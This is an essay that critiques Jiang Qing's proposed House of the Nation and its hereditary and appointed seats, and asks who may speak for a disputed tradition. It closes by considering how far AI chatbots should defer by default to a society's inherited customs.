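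A family can also teach its children things that books do not. The Kongs plausibly did, since they kept their archives and performed the same rites for centuries. Other families are less likely to have done so. After the Qing dynasty fell, many members of the imperial clan took the surname Jin, and some hid their origins because it was dangerous to be a Manchu aristocrat. Their grandchildren may have inherited little of the court's culture beyond a few stories.

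Jiang could say instead that the descendants represent the past while the professors supply the knowledge, and legislatures do need people who are not experts. But an elected member represents a district because its voters can replace him if he neglects them. A descendant of the Tang emperors is not accountable to them in this way, and sharing a minuscule part of their ancestry gives him no special way of knowing what they would have wanted.

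### The Duke's power to appoint

Under Jiang's constitution, the Duke alone chooses the chamber's members, and he inherits his position from his father. Jiang would reply that independence from voters is often a virtue. He thinks elections reward "demagoguery, self-projection, performance, fawning, hypocrisy", and that a worthy person has to become small-minded to win one. Most democracies likewise keep their senior judges independent of voters by not electing them. But those judges usually have to show legal learning before they are appointed, and they publish reasons for their decisions, while the Duke would not have to do either.

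The other two chambers would check the House of the Nation, as Jiang says, and on ordinary laws they could outvote it. This limits the harm that a badly chosen chamber could do, but it does not justify the way the Duke chooses its members, because the other chambers could outvote the House however its members were chosen.

Jiang also calls the monarch symbolic, but in Bell's summary of the plan the legislature has "real political (legislative) power", and the monarch would share in that power by choosing the members of one of its three chambers. Jiang's defence of the monarchy does not justify this role, because he wants people to direct their loyalty to someone who stands apart from those who govern. If the Duke filled the chamber with allies who blocked a popular candidate for chief executive, citizens would have to oppose the person who was supposed to embody their state.

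Bell proposes term limits and stiff penalties for corruption to restrain the members of the Academy. These measures would also work for the ordinary members of the House of the Nation. A term limit would make little sense for the Duke, since a monarch replaced every ten years would be a poor symbol of continuity.

### Confucians against hereditary office

The Gongyang Commentary, Jiang's main authority, rejects hereditary ministers. Under the summer of 720 BCE, the third year of Duke Yin, the *Annals* record the death of someone they call only "the Yin clan". The commentators explain that he was a great officer of the Zhou king and ask why the entry uses such a lowly form of his name. In the Chinese text of the Chinese Text Project's *Duke Yin Year 3*, they answer that the wording demotes him to criticize hereditary ministers, because "hereditary ministers are contrary to ritual" (*shi qing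 fei li ye*). The rival Zuo Commentary has a different Chinese character here and takes the entry to be about the duke's mother, but Jiang follows the Gongyang. The Japanese scholar Noma Fumichika treats the phrase as more than a passing remark, giving it its own heading in his survey of the commentary's thought.

He Xiu, whose second-century notes became the standard guide to the Gongyang, gives two reasons: rulers ought to choose ministers for their worth, and a family that keeps high office for generations collects so many favours and so much power that it can threaten the throne. The Yin clan later backed a pretender to the Zhou kingship, and the head of another ministerial family murdered the duke of Qi.

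The commentary treats rulers differently. Later in the same chapter, it tells how Duke Xuan of Song passed over his son and left the state to his brother. The brother tried to repay him by banishing his own sons and leaving the state to Duke Xuan's son, but one of the banished sons then killed him. The commentators blame Duke Xuan because he departed from the regular succession.

The distinction helps Jiang defend the ordinary members of the House of the Nation. Unlike hereditary ministers, whose sons succeeded them, these members could not leave their seats to anyone. The Duke is harder to classify. The Gongyang school accepted hereditary rulers who really ruled and appointed their own ministers, so it would accept the Duke's powers if he is a ruler of that kind. But Jiang insists that he is not calling for a return to the imperial system. If the Duke is instead one high officer among several,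 he should not inherit his post.

Jiang also counts Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, among the thinkers who developed the political tradition he is reviving. Xunzi wrote that the sons and grandsons of kings, dukes and great officers should become commoners if they could not keep to ritual and duty, and that the descendants of commoners should become ministers if they had studied and behaved well. In another chapter, he lists promotion by lineage among the habits of a disordered age, in which a family with a worthy ancestor stays eminent even if its living members behave like the worst tyrants in history. These passages are hard to reconcile with reserving a category of lawmakers for the descendants of sages.

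Mencius gives Jiang more support. He told the king of Qi that families who have served as ministers for generations, rather than tall trees, make a state ancient. Much like Jiang, he connects continuity with descent. But he then advised the king to promote a man only after the people of the state had called him worthy and the king had looked into it himself. Elsewhere he praised King Wen of Zhou for giving officers hereditary salaries, and quoted with approval an old covenant among the lords that barred officers from holding hereditary posts. A follower of Mencius could reasonably support paying the sages' descendants a pension while keeping them out of the legislature.

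The civil service examinations, which the Sui dynasty introduced around 605 and the Qing abolished in 1905, moved Chinese government further away from hereditary office. They were never open to everyone, and rich families could afford better tutors, but a minister's son who failed them had no right to his father's post. If thirteen centuries of practice count as part of China's political tradition, selection by learning has a better claim to historical legitimacy than selection by birth.

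Under the Gongyang rule, a new dynasty should honour the heirs of the two before it, who had no part in governing the realm. In 78 BCE the Gongyang scholar Sui Meng tried to use this rule against the reigning family. He took several strange omens, including a dead tree that had come back to life, to mean that a commoner was about to become emperor. He urged the court to search for the worthiest man in the realm, and said the emperor should give up the throne to him and retire to a small territory, like the heirs of the Shang and Zhou. The court executed Sui Meng. *Selections from the Gongyang Commentary to the Spring and Autumn Annals* connects the story with a tension between Han Confucians and the hereditary autocracy they served.

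Sui Meng saw an honoured title as something a family received when it gave up power to someone better. This exception would cover a ceremonial Duke, and perhaps a modest allowance for the descendants of the Qing, but not a vote in the legislature.

### The House of Lords and Lesotho's chiefs

Until this year, Britain also had lawmakers who owed their seats to their ancestors. An act of 1999 removed more than 600 hereditary peers from the House of Lords but left 92 seats as a compromise. When one of these seats fell vacant, the hereditary peers usually elected a replacement from among people with inherited titles. One such election in 2016 had seven candidates and three voters.

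The UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* ended the arrangement. It received royal assent on 18 March, and the remaining hereditary peers lost their seats when the parliamentary session closed on 29 April. The government argued in its press release, *Hereditary Peers Bill passes in House of Lords*, that nobody should vote on laws solely because of an inheritance.

The House of Lords Library counted 85 hereditary members on 10 March. All were men, and 44 were Conservatives while four were Labour. Selection by birth had therefore produced a group with a political leaning, although nobody had designed it that way. The library also records the best argument in the peers' favour, which was that they knew the work. One of them, Lord Trefgarne, had been a member for more than 63 years, and the opposition relied on hereditary peers in committees and as spokesmen. The government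 responded by offering extra life peerages, which the holder cannot pass on. About a third of the hereditary members (29) received one and so kept a place in the House, but Britain stopped recruiting hereditary members' heirs.

Britain has kept its monarch but no longer has hereditary seats in parliament, so a country can accept Jiang's case for a symbolic monarch without accepting the House of the Nation.

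According to the same press release, Lesotho's Senate was the only other legislative body with a hereditary element, but in Tonga the holders of noble titles also elect nine members of the assembly from among themselves. Lesotho is still the closer comparison with Jiang's plan, because it has a separate chamber based on tradition. Kujenga Amani's *Lesotho's National Assembly and Senate at Loggerheads over Peace Reforms* (2025) describes a Senate of 22 principal chiefs and 11 members nominated by the king.

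Lesotho's founders created the Senate because they worried about what chiefs would do in the elected chamber. According to the Government of Lesotho's *The Senate*, a constitutional commission unanimously agreed that mixing chiefs with elected members, as the country had done since 1959, would make responsible government almost impossible. Its members disagreed about whether to exclude the chiefs altogether, and the commission gave them a second chamber that could review and delay laws but not propose them. Jiang's House of the Nation would have more power, since it could pass a law jointly with another chamber and block a chief executive by itself.

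Unlike the descendants of Chinese emperors, the chiefs are also local authorities who answer to living people, and a villager with a grievance knows whom to see. The Senate of Lesotho's *Daily Hansard* (2026) lists the chiefs by the places they are responsible for, such as Matsieng, Leribe and Mokhotlong. Jiang could also cite the recent quarrel over constitutional reforms, in which the Senate demanded that the elected assembly carry out the people's will. Hereditary members can sometimes speak up for the public against its elected representatives, but they are more credible when they answer to a local community.

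Lesotho also shows how male-line succession disadvantages women. Senate Masupha (Senate is her first name) was the eldest child of a principal chief, but the law barred her from succeeding him because she was female. She argued that this was unconstitutional discrimination. She lost in May 2013 (*Masupha v Senior Resident Magistrate for the Subordinate Court of Berea*, LesothoLII, 2013) and again on appeal a year later, when the judge said that modernising the rule was a matter for parliament, CNN (2018) reported. Principal chiefs have seats in the Senate, so the rule also kept her out of the legislature. Women can become chiefs in Lesotho only as widows of chiefs.

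According to Newsday's *Govt changes stance on Royal succession*, the first court reasoned that chieftainship was inherently undemocratic and excluded younger and illegitimate sons as well as daughters. This defends one exclusion by pointing to others. The custom is old. Matsela (2025), in *Succession to chieftainship for women under Lesotho's 1993 Constitution*, notes that the first law in the 1903 version of the country's written customary code dealt with succession. The custom may also be popular, since a government minister told African human rights officials that a recent reform process had found a preference for keeping the traditional rules. In Jiang's terms, age and popularity would give such a rule the legitimacy of earth and of the human, but neither gives Senate Masupha a reason to think that the rule treated her fairly.

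### Other ways to fill the seats

Wang's alternative to Jiang's constitution includes choosing people by lot. A lottery among registered descendants would end the Duke's power to choose members but keep the privilege of birth. A lottery among all citizens would end both, and because people share ancestors so widely, most members would probably still be descendants of sages, emperors and patriots. Jiang would lose the visible connection between a member and a famous name. He would mind losing the guidance of the worthy more, because he does not believe that ordinary people are equally fit to interpret the tradition.

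Selecting members by learning best fits Jiang's authorities and would satisfy Xunzi and He Xiu. Candidates could sit an examination in Chinese history, or universities and learned societies could choose them. A descendant of Confucius who knew the subject would be as eligible as anyone else. But Jiang already has a chamber of examined scholars, the House of Ru. He would need to keep the two apart, perhaps by testing candidates for the House of Ru in the classics and candidates for the House of the Nation in history, law and the country's various religions. Otherwise the legitimacy of earth would not be represented separately from that of heaven.

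Jiang would probably find election the least attractive solution. If the whole public voted, the House of the Nation would become a second House of the People, with candidates who flattered the electorate. Elections within particular bodies, such as Bell's proposal that each religion choose its own members, would avoid some of this, but they would work badly for descendants. Most descendants of the Tang emperors do not know about their ancestry, and an electorate limited to the few families with good records could end up as small as the one in a 2016 House of Lords by-election, in which three peers voted.

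Jiang could combine these methods by having religious bodies elect their members, choosing the historians by examination, and filling the seats reserved for descendants by lottery. He would give up least by taking the appointments away from the Duke. This would preserve the symbolic monarchy and the idea that a nation's past should be represented in its legislature. The Duke could still open the chamber's sessions, perform the sacrifices to his ancestor and speak in public about the rivers and the climate, which would give him a larger role in government than the heirs of the Shang had under the Zhou.

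## Who can speak for a tradition that its members dispute?

Even if China chose the members of the House of the Nation fairly, the members would still have to agree on what the nation's tradition is. Jiang thinks this is already known. He holds that Chinese culture is Confucian at its core, that the sages set down this core in the classics, and that scholars who have mastered the classics can explain it to everyone else. His critics dispute all three claims.

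### Great and little traditions

Wang makes the most damaging criticism. He notes that two scholars had collected 164 definitions of culture by 1952, and he takes Jiang's use of the word to mean the values that a society hands down. He borrows the American anthropologist Robert Redfield's distinction between the "great tradition", which elites record in classic texts, and the "little tradition", which ordinary people practise in daily life and pass on by word of mouth. Wang thinks both traditions keep changing and influence each other.

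In the twelfth century Zhu Xi wrote the *Family Rituals*, a manual that told families not to hold Buddhist services for their dead, but many kept hiring monks. He also included offerings at the grave, which had little basis in the ancient classics, because the custom was so widespread. Someone who knew only the classics would not have expected Chinese families to mourn with either Buddhist services or grave offerings.

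Wang accuses Jiang of treating tradition as a "heavenly book" that the sages finished long ago and that only Confucian scholars and other cultural elites can decode. He argues that if tradition is alive, ordinary people should share in interpreting it.

Jiang could accept part of this, since he told Lo that everyday habits may change as long as the spiritual values above them do not. But someone has to decide whether a custom, such as allowing only men to lead ancestral rites, is a habit or a value. That is a matter of interpretation, which Jiang would leave mainly to scholars. The House of the Nation gives a somewhat wider group a say, including Buddhists, Daoists and others. It has no category for farmers or temple caretakers, though the Duke could appoint some as "worthies".

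Wang's conclusion needs some qualification, because people can keep up a custom without being able to explain it, just as most native speakers cannot state the rules of their own grammar. This is a good reason to involve scholars. But scholars who claimed that nearly all of a tradition's members were practicing it wrongly would misunderstand their role, as would a grammarian who made the same claim about the speakers of a language.

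Scholars are not always trustworthy guardians either. Wang gives the example of Wang Yitang, a celebrated master of classical learning who held high office in Japanese-occupied north China. He opened an academy for the classics while helping with the campaigns to crush resistance. He would have passed any examination for the House of Ru. Wang asks who would be qualified to tell true Confucians from false ones, and Jiang can hardly answer "other Confucians" without raising the same question about them.

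### Wang's alternative

Wang proposes keeping Jiang's three places but changing what fills them. In his "Chinese socialist democracy", socialism takes the place of heaven, democracy the place of the human, and Chinese civilisation the place of earth. He means a civilisation of many peoples that keeps renewing itself and is broader than the culture of the Han, China's ethnic majority, and broader still than Confucianism. He also adapts a line of Mao's poetry in which all 600 million Chinese are sage kings, raising the number to 1.3 billion.

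Wang also uses one of Jiang's own arguments against him. Jiang rejects a global ethics and defends China's native ethics. Wang replies that Confucian ethics is only one branch of that native ethics, and that giving it a monopoly would replace a Western-centred view with a Confucian-centred one. This objection is hard to answer, especially for Jiang, who cares so much about a culture's right to be itself.

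Wang's version has a disadvantage, since the more broadly a civilisation is defined, the less it rules out. If everything the Chinese have done belongs to it, then so do foot-binding and the wrecking of Confucian temples, and hardly any government could fail the test of continuity. Jiang's narrower account at least has definite consequences. Wang may not mind that his version rules out so little, because he thinks legitimacy depends on acceptance.

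He is also less consistent about popular interpretation than he seems. Sang He counts him among the leading defenders of the party-state. Sang also observes that scholars from the New Left, who criticised China's market reforms, object to elitism when they discuss Jiang but rarely when their own allies defend rule by a virtuous few. If ordinary people should help interpret Chinese culture, they should also help interpret socialism, a task the Party has so far reserved for itself.

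### Citizens who disagree

Joseph Chan, a political theorist who wants to combine Confucian values with elections, objects on behalf of citizens who are not Confucians (summarised in Albert Chen, *Three Political Confucianisms and Half a Century*, 2011). Chan borrows the American philosopher John Rawls's notion of a "comprehensive doctrine", a general view of what matters in life, such as a religion or a philosophy. Chinese citizens hold many such doctrines, and Chan argues that a state that bases its rule on one of them shows disrespect to everyone who holds another.

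According to Chen, Jiang wants the constitution to give Confucianism official standing, and he wants a Confucian Association that would have a privileged place in religious life and design the rites for state ceremonies. Jiang replies to critics that other religions and ideas would remain free, and he points to the Church of England as a precedent. Xiao Qiang quotes a more general defence from Kang Xiaoguang, another advocate of a Confucian state, who thinks any stable and efficient society needs mainstream values and has a responsibility to spread them.

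Kang is partly right, because schools in liberal democracies also teach children to be honest and to tolerate people they disagree with. But Jiang also wants the state to endorse a reason for such values, and citizens who agree that children should respect their parents can still disagree about whether the reason is heaven, God or human nature.

Toleration also does not fully answer Chan, whose complaint is about respect. A Chinese Muslim may be free to pray and still resent a constitution that treats her as an outsider to her own country's tradition. The English precedent is weaker than Jiang suggests, because the Church of England cannot veto laws and few people now think that an English person becomes less English by turning Catholic. Jiang, by contrast, has written that China's national identity would perish if most Chinese became Christians, even though they would be free to convert.

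### One canon, several readings

Even if every Chinese citizen were Confucian, they might disagree about government. Dongxian Jiang (2021) shows this in *Defending Constitutional Democracy on Confucian Terms* by examining the dispute between Stephen Angle and traditionalists such as Jiang Qing.

Angle holds that the core of Confucianism is that every person should grow in virtue, with sagehood as the goal. He follows Mou Zongsan in arguing that an unchecked ruler who thinks himself a sage will force his own idea of virtue on everyone else and so prevent them from developing theirs. Angle concludes that Confucians need rights, the rule of law and democratic elections, even though their predecessors supported monarchy.

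Dongxian Jiang constructs a reply for the traditionalists. The philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) compared sages to pieces of gold, which can be equally pure whether they weigh one ounce or many. A peasant's son who treats his parents well is on the way to sagehood and doesn't need a vote or an office to get there. So people may be morally equal in Angle's sense without being politically equal. Traditionalists can add that institutions have always been as central to Confucianism as ethics, and that the Gongyang school is no less a living branch of the tradition than Angle's, since it revived strongly in the nineteenth century.

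Dongxian Jiang considers the traditionalists' politics dangerous, but doubts that anyone can defeat them by quoting Confucian texts. He advises Chinese democrats to defend democracy on its merits instead. The history of modern Confucianism supports him. Xu Fuguan, one of the New Confucians whose politics Jiang Qing rejects, wrote that anyone who really understands Chinese culture will see democracy as a development that the culture itself requires.

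Some readings are still better than others. It would be wrong, for example, to read the Gongyang Commentary as support for hereditary ministers. But the texts rule out only some positions and allow several others, which is enough to cast doubt on a chamber of scholars that claims to know what heaven wants.

Dongxian Jiang explains that the Gongyang scholars handed down a method of decoding the *Annals* anew for the problems of each age. Jiang Qing can therefore follow Dong Zhongshu without adopting the institutions Dong proposed. Zeng Yi, a younger scholar of the same school, sets aside Jiang Qing's three kinds of legitimacy and three chambers but still regards himself as following him. This flexibility protects Jiang Qing from the charge that he has misread his sources, but it also creates a problem for his appeal to continuity. If almost any new institution can count as faithful, it is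 hard to see what a government would have to do to break with the past.

### Does history since 1911 count?

Jiang wants Chinese politics to follow the inner logic of Chinese culture. Xiao Qiang points out that history formed this culture, and asks whether it also includes the doctrines of Sun Yat-sen and the thought of Hu Shi, a leading liberal of the May Fourth era. He also argues that living people already carry their country's morality and culture, so Jiang has no need to invent two more carriers, the House of Ru and the House of the Nation, to burden them.

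Ge Zhaoguang, a historian at Fudan University in Shanghai, doubts in *If Horses Had Wings* (2017) that even the older history supports Jiang. He reminds the Mainland New Confucians how dynasties began. The Han came out of a war between rival armies, the Tang settled its succession with a palace massacre, and the founder of the Song took the throne from a widow and her child. Once in power, emperors sacrificed to heaven, reported lucky omens and condemned the previous dynasty to try to prove that they deserved to rule. Ge concludes that Confucian scholars cannot confer legitimacy on themselves any more than aristocrats can.

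The bloodshed does not quite refute Jiang, who never said that the dynasties lived up to his ideal. Emperors would have had little reason to invoke omens unless they believed that their subjects expected more of them than force. But Ge's examples make it difficult for Jiang to exclude the twentieth century because of its violence, since excluding every period of conquest and propaganda would also exclude most of imperial history.

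Gan Yang's modern version of "connecting the three systems" links Confucius, Mao and Deng without rejecting any of them. According to Sang He, Gan argues that Mao's disruption of central planning prepared the ground for growth under Deng, and that traditional civilisation is the foundation of all of modern China. Gan calls the goal of China's reforms "Confucian socialism". Part of the appeal is that a family with a Confucian great-grandfather and a Red Guard grandfather doesn't have to disown either of them.

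But Gan's version makes it easy to forget that the Red Guards attacked Confucius in Mao's name and that Deng's reforms undid much of what Mao had built. It also changes the purpose of the old doctrine. The Han scholars kept the three systems distinct, so the heirs of fallen dynasties reminded the ruling house that it too could lose the throne. Gan removes that reminder by joining the systems into a single story that leads to the present government.

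Other scholars have used the same method to reach a different conclusion. Sang He describes how Gao Quanxi starts from the Qing dynasty's 1912 abdication edict, which Gao reads as an agreement that transferred sovereignty to the republic. On this reading, modern China began with a peaceful compromise. That is unwelcome to the Communist Party, which came to power by revolution, and the legal scholar Ling Bin attacked the agreement as a private deal over something that belonged to the public.

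History since 1911 is clearly part of what the Chinese have inherited. Jiang, Gan and Gao disagree about which parts of that inheritance deserve to continue. They cannot settle this by showing that something happened in China, so they have to give other reasons, about justice or about what has worked.

### Women, non-Han peoples and dissenters

Some of the Mainland New Confucians' social proposals would change the lives of people who had little part in drafting them. Ge reports plans to rebuild lineages and ancestral temples in the countryside, and one scholar's suggestion to replace village elections with rule by ritual and seniority. Men would deal with the outside world while women stayed at home, and a divorced wife would receive no share of the family's property. Some of these scholars have revived an old defence of concubinage, which compares a husband to a teapot that needs several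 cups. Ge says that even women scholars who enjoy debating with them could not accept this.

He does not attribute these ideas to Jiang Qing in particular, and he admits that he has not paid attention to differences within the movement. His essay is therefore poor evidence of what Jiang wants for women, but it does show what some men are willing to call tradition. The House of the Nation would give women little protection against such claims, since it reserves no seats for them and several of its categories favour men.

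Non-Han peoples, who numbered about 125 million in the 2020 census, would do somewhat better. Muslims and Tibetan Buddhists have their own categories. By Xiao's account, the most binding kind of bill needs the approval of all three houses, so these members could sometimes help block a law. But the Duke would choose them as believers, so a Uyghur who is not religious, or a Zhuang farmer from Guangxi, would have no obvious place.

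Ge worries more about the old distinction between Chinese and barbarians, which some of Jiang's allies have revived. One of them said that the Chinese would "barbarize" themselves by accepting universal values from outside. Ge objects that this turns a disagreement over ideas into a conflict between races or civilisations. The classics offer a better model, since Mencius described Shun as an eastern barbarian and King Wen of Zhou as a western one, and Jiang's orthodox line of sages includes both.

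Admirers of Kang Youwei have a more serious argument about the non-Han peoples. The Qing emperors had ruled Han, Manchus, Mongols and Tibetans alike, and the republic inherited their territory with nothing to replace the throne. Kang thought a symbolic monarch and a national religion could hold the country together. Ge agrees that the problem is real but would solve it with equal citizenship, which gives every group the same reason to be loyal. A descendant of Confucius also seems a poor choice for Kang's purpose. The Qing emperors won over Mongols and Tibetans largely as patrons of Buddhism, and Confucius would have meant much less to either group.

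Dissenters within the Han majority are the easiest to overlook, because their critics can accuse them of siding with the West. Ying-kit Chan finds that Jiang and other New Confucians argued about same-sex marriage by "bifurcation", dividing the issue into opposed concepts. This division does not easily fit people who belong on both sides, such as a gay couple who faithfully tend their parents' graves. Dissent also has a place in the tradition. The *Classic of Filial Piety* says a son must argue with his father when his father is about to do wrong.

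### The Party as spokesman

The Communist Party is the most powerful body that claims to speak for Chinese tradition. In November 2013 Xi Jinping visited Qufu, Confucius's home town, and the following September he addressed the International Confucian Association. Ge describes how much this excited the Mainland New Confucians. In 2016 Jiang and four others published *China Must Reconfucianize* in Singapore, with an appendix titled "Xi Jinping, the Red New Confucian".

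Ge also quotes Jiang as saying that throughout history the government has used Confucians and Confucians have used the government. This is candid, but it makes political Confucianism look rather similar to the "politicized" kind that Jiang despises. Ge suggests that such scholars should remember Dong Zhongshu. After he had helped persuade the emperor to favour Confucianism, rivals pushed him aside, and he spent the rest of his life at home with his books.

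Something similar may have happened to Jiang. *Systemic Suppression*, an August 2025 opinion essay in The Diplomat, argues that the Party has kept Confucian words such as filial piety, loyalty and harmony but shut out the idea of a moral authority above the state. The essay says that official guidance in 2015 told editors to avoid "speculative institutional schemes derived from pre-modern systems" unless they could present them as socialist, and that Jiang's academy lost its legal registration in 2016.

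The essay probably exaggerates the change under Xi. It describes 2004 to 2012 as a period when alternative Confucianism had some freedom, but Chen noted in 2011 that one of Jiang's main books had been published in Taiwan and not on the mainland. A mainland journal also printed long passages of Jiang's work in 2017, although only because Xiao was attacking them. Still, the general picture is believable, because no ruling party would welcome a chamber of scholars that could veto its laws, and the Chinese Communist Party can decide which Confucians get published.

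The Party's power to silence the tradition's members weakens its claim to speak for the tradition, because their failure to contradict the Party is poor evidence that they agree with it.

### Four tests of standing

A person's claim to speak for a tradition might rest on descent, learning, living practice, or authorisation by those who share the practice. These grounds often support different people's claims.

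Suppose the Lin lineage, in a village in Fujian, has rebuilt its ancestral hall, where by custom only men lead the spring rite. One member dies and leaves a daughter, Lin Mei, but no son. His nephew says tradition makes him the heir, who should perform the rites for the dead man and inherit his house. China's civil code gives sons and daughters equal inheritance rights, so a court would side with Lin Mei. But the nephew wants the law to recognise the lineage's custom, which would require someone to say what the custom is.

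Descent does not decide who can speak for the tradition, because Lin Mei and the nephew disagree about which kind of descent counts. Lin Mei is the dead man's closest descendant, while the nephew belongs to the male line and will pass on the surname. The lineage's senior man could speak for everyone, but he owes his own position to the rule in dispute.

A historian could tell the Lins that Ming and Qing law favoured a nephew over a daughter when a man had no son. But some thirteenth-century judges cited a rule that gave a daughter half as much as a son once both parents were dead, although historians disagree about how widely it applied. The republic's civil code gave daughters equal inheritance rights in 1931. The ancient ritual texts did not allow commoners to have ancestral temples, and halls like the Lins' became common only from about the sixteenth century. So the nephew cannot say that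 his version of the custom goes back to Confucius. But a historian cannot tell the Lins which century to follow, and scholars with different politics would recommend different ones.

The test of living practice may favour Lin Mei if, say, she has looked after the family altar for twenty years while her cousin has worked in Shanghai and come home for the spring festival. The one-child policy (about 1980 to 2015) left many Chinese parents with a daughter and no son, and many of these daughters now do what the ritual manuals expected of sons. The little tradition is changing, as Wang says it does. But the same test works against Lin Mei in the ancestral hall, because the lineage has never let a woman lead the spring rite and so no woman can show that she has practised it.

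The Lins could also vote on who should speak for them. If only the men in the genealogy vote, the nephew will probably win. The result might be different if wives who had married into the lineage and daughters who had married out of it also voted. No vote can decide who was entitled to take part in it. The best rule is probably to include everyone the custom binds or deprives of something, since they have to live with the result. Even then, the majority's choice of a spokesman would not show that Lin Mei should lose her father's house.

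When the tests disagree, it helps to ask what the spokesman is needed for. Historians can best describe what the Lins used to do, and the people who keep up the rites can best describe what they do now. But a spokesman needs authorisation to commit other people, for instance by telling a legislature that the lineage accepts a new law. Descent adds little beyond identifying some of the people who have a stake in the answer.

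Jiang's House of the Nation is weakest on authorisation. Its members include scholars, religious practitioners and descendants of famous people, but under his plan the Duke appoints them all. If the nephew's request came before the chamber, a professor could explain Song dynasty law and a descendant of the sages could explain what a lineage means to its members, but neither Lin Mei nor any other woman in the village would have chosen anyone there to speak for her.

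## Should AI systems defer by default to a society's inherited practices?

A woman in Lin Mei's position can ask both the senior man of her lineage and an AI chatbot what custom requires of her. He speaks for a few hundred relatives, while the chatbot answers people in Fujian, Lagos and Ohio, usually without knowing which customs they grew up with. Its developers therefore have to decide how much weight it should give to inherited practices by default.

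Jiang wrote about states and did not apply his theory to AI, and a chatbot does not rule anyone. But his reasons for respecting the past are general enough to test on AI systems that advise people, though some apply better than others.

### Defaults and degrees

A default is what an AI system does when neither the user nor the business deploying it has said otherwise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as the assistant's "best guess". Developers can't avoid having defaults, because a model that drafts a wedding invitation has to list one partner's parents first.

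A model's default matters more when the model serves many societies. Suppose ten million people a year ask a model whether to take in an ageing parent, and its default changes the decision for one in a hundred. The default would then change the living arrangements of a hundred thousand families a year, far more than any village elder could influence.

A model can respond to a custom in four degrees: by knowing it, describing it fairly, following it unless asked otherwise, or upholding it against the user's wishes. Suppose a woman in Guangzhou asks a model for present ideas for her grandfather's eightieth birthday. In Chinese, "to give a clock" sounds the same as "to attend a deathbed", so clocks are considered bad presents. A model that knows the custom can tell her this. If it describes the custom fairly, it explains the pun without calling it a silly superstition or implying that every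 Chinese family minds. If it follows the custom, it leaves clocks off its list but helps her order one if she asks. If it upholds the custom, it refuses to order a clock even though her grandfather collects them.

Knowing and describing are matters of accuracy. Only following and upholding are deference, because they let the custom affect what the woman gets.

It is hard for an AI system even to know a society's inherited practices accurately. A language model learns mostly from written text, so it is likely to know more about what Robert Redfield called the great tradition, which scholars and priests teach and write down, than about the little tradition of ordinary villagers. It may be able to recite Zhu Xi's rules for mourning but know little about how local families mourn.

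### Carrying over the four grounds

The argument from identity changes most when it is applied to AI systems instead of states. Jiang thinks a Chinese government ought to continue Chinese culture because the culture belongs to the people it governs. A model has no nation of its own. Its developer has a home country, but its training text comes from many countries, so the argument can apply to a model only through the identity of its users. If a foreign-built chatbot treated everyone as a Californian, its other users would have a mild version of the complaint that a conquered people has against an occupier who closes its schools.

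That is a reason to follow customs that matter to the user, but not customs she has rejected. Her relatives may still care about them, but they can tell her so themselves. The model also needs information about her background beyond her language, since someone who writes in Chinese may live in Guangzhou, Penang or Vancouver, and may be Baptist.

The argument from duty treats the living as trustees of a society's practices for past and future generations. Although a model is not an heir to those practices, its developers could still damage them. If hundreds of millions of people ask the same few models how to marry, mourn and bring up children, and the models all give similar answers, customs could disappear without any community deciding to give them up. Future generations would then have fewer ways of living to choose from. This is a good reason to avoid a single worldwide default, but not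 a reason for strong deference, because a model that kept repeating the inherited version of a custom would make it harder for the custom's own followers to revise it.

Of the arguments for deferring to tradition, the one from experience applies best to AI systems, because people often follow useful customs without knowing why they work. The Tukano of the Colombian Amazon spend days scraping, grating, washing and resting bitter cassava before they eat it. A model trying to save them time might suggest just boiling the roots, which would remove the bitter taste but can leave enough cyanide to poison people slowly over the years. A model that encounters an unfamiliar custom should therefore find out what it might be for before proposing to drop it, as Burke advised philosophers to do with prejudices.

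A custom's long survival is weaker evidence of its value when conditions have changed. Customs about caring for parents developed when few people lived to eighty and those who did often had several children nearby. Survival is also weaker evidence when the people a custom harmed had no say in it, because trial and error improves a practice only if the people in charge notice the errors. If sons inherited everything and daughters could not object, the custom's survival shows at most that it suited the people who could have changed it.

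The argument from stability gives developers a practical reason to have their models follow harmless conventions, since a model that ignores local manners will annoy people and may provoke a ban. It also supports having AI systems act in familiar ways when they buy things and write software, as they now do with little supervision, because people can then keep track of them more easily. The argument does not show that the people they work for should live conventionally.

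Together, these arguments support following a custom when the user seems to share it, a wrong guess would do her little harm, and she can easily correct it. None supports holding her to a custom she rejects. A model may still have to refuse some requests, such as help vandalising a neighbour's family grave, but the reason is then the harm to the neighbour, which would be the same if the grave were new.

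### Good behaviour as local convention

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, would give convention a much larger role. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, they start from the problem of how people who disagree can live together. They think people mostly act by completing a pattern, as a language model does, so each person does what someone like them would do in a similar situation.

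A convention, in their terms, is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A sanction is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval. A norm is behaviour encouraged by a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctions. An AI system behaves well if it fits the norms of its setting, so a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service assistant.

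They also borrow the philosopher Michael Walzer's distinction between a culture's "thick" morality, with its detailed ideas of honour, piety and duty, and "thin" principles that might hold everywhere. They argue that people inside a culture can't easily tell which of their rules are thick and which are thin, because breaking either kind feels equally wrong. A developer that tries to build in only thin principles will therefore bring in some of its own thick ones.

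In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would converge on one set of values. They prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's comparison of moral progress to sewing a large patchwork quilt. They want AI systems to have more information about their setting because, they argue, a developer without it has to choose a default bland enough for the least forgiving audience. They also want AI systems to keep adapting to feedback, communities to customise the systems they use, and decisions to be spread among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

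Jiang would welcome the attack on universal values in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), but not the reasons for it. Two of the basic facts the paper lists about norms are that their content is largely arbitrary and that they can change rapidly. On this account, a year-old convention in an online game can bind its players just as an ancient rite binds a lineage. The theory supports deferring to the norms a community now enforces, regardless of their age.

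Leibo and colleagues admit that norms can be bad. They mention slavery, which slaveholding societies considered appropriate, and research showing that women volunteer, and are asked to volunteer, for unrewarding tasks more often than men. In the 2025 paper, they answer the charge of relativism by saying that a quilt's patterns can vary as long as the stitching is solid. Communities would customise their systems within broader social limits, and the companies that build the underlying models would maintain basic safety guardrails.

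The broader limits don't help, however, if the whole society shares the bad norm. The guardrails might help, but a company's staff would have to write them, and according to the theory itself, the staff can't reliably tell which of their principles are universal and which are local.

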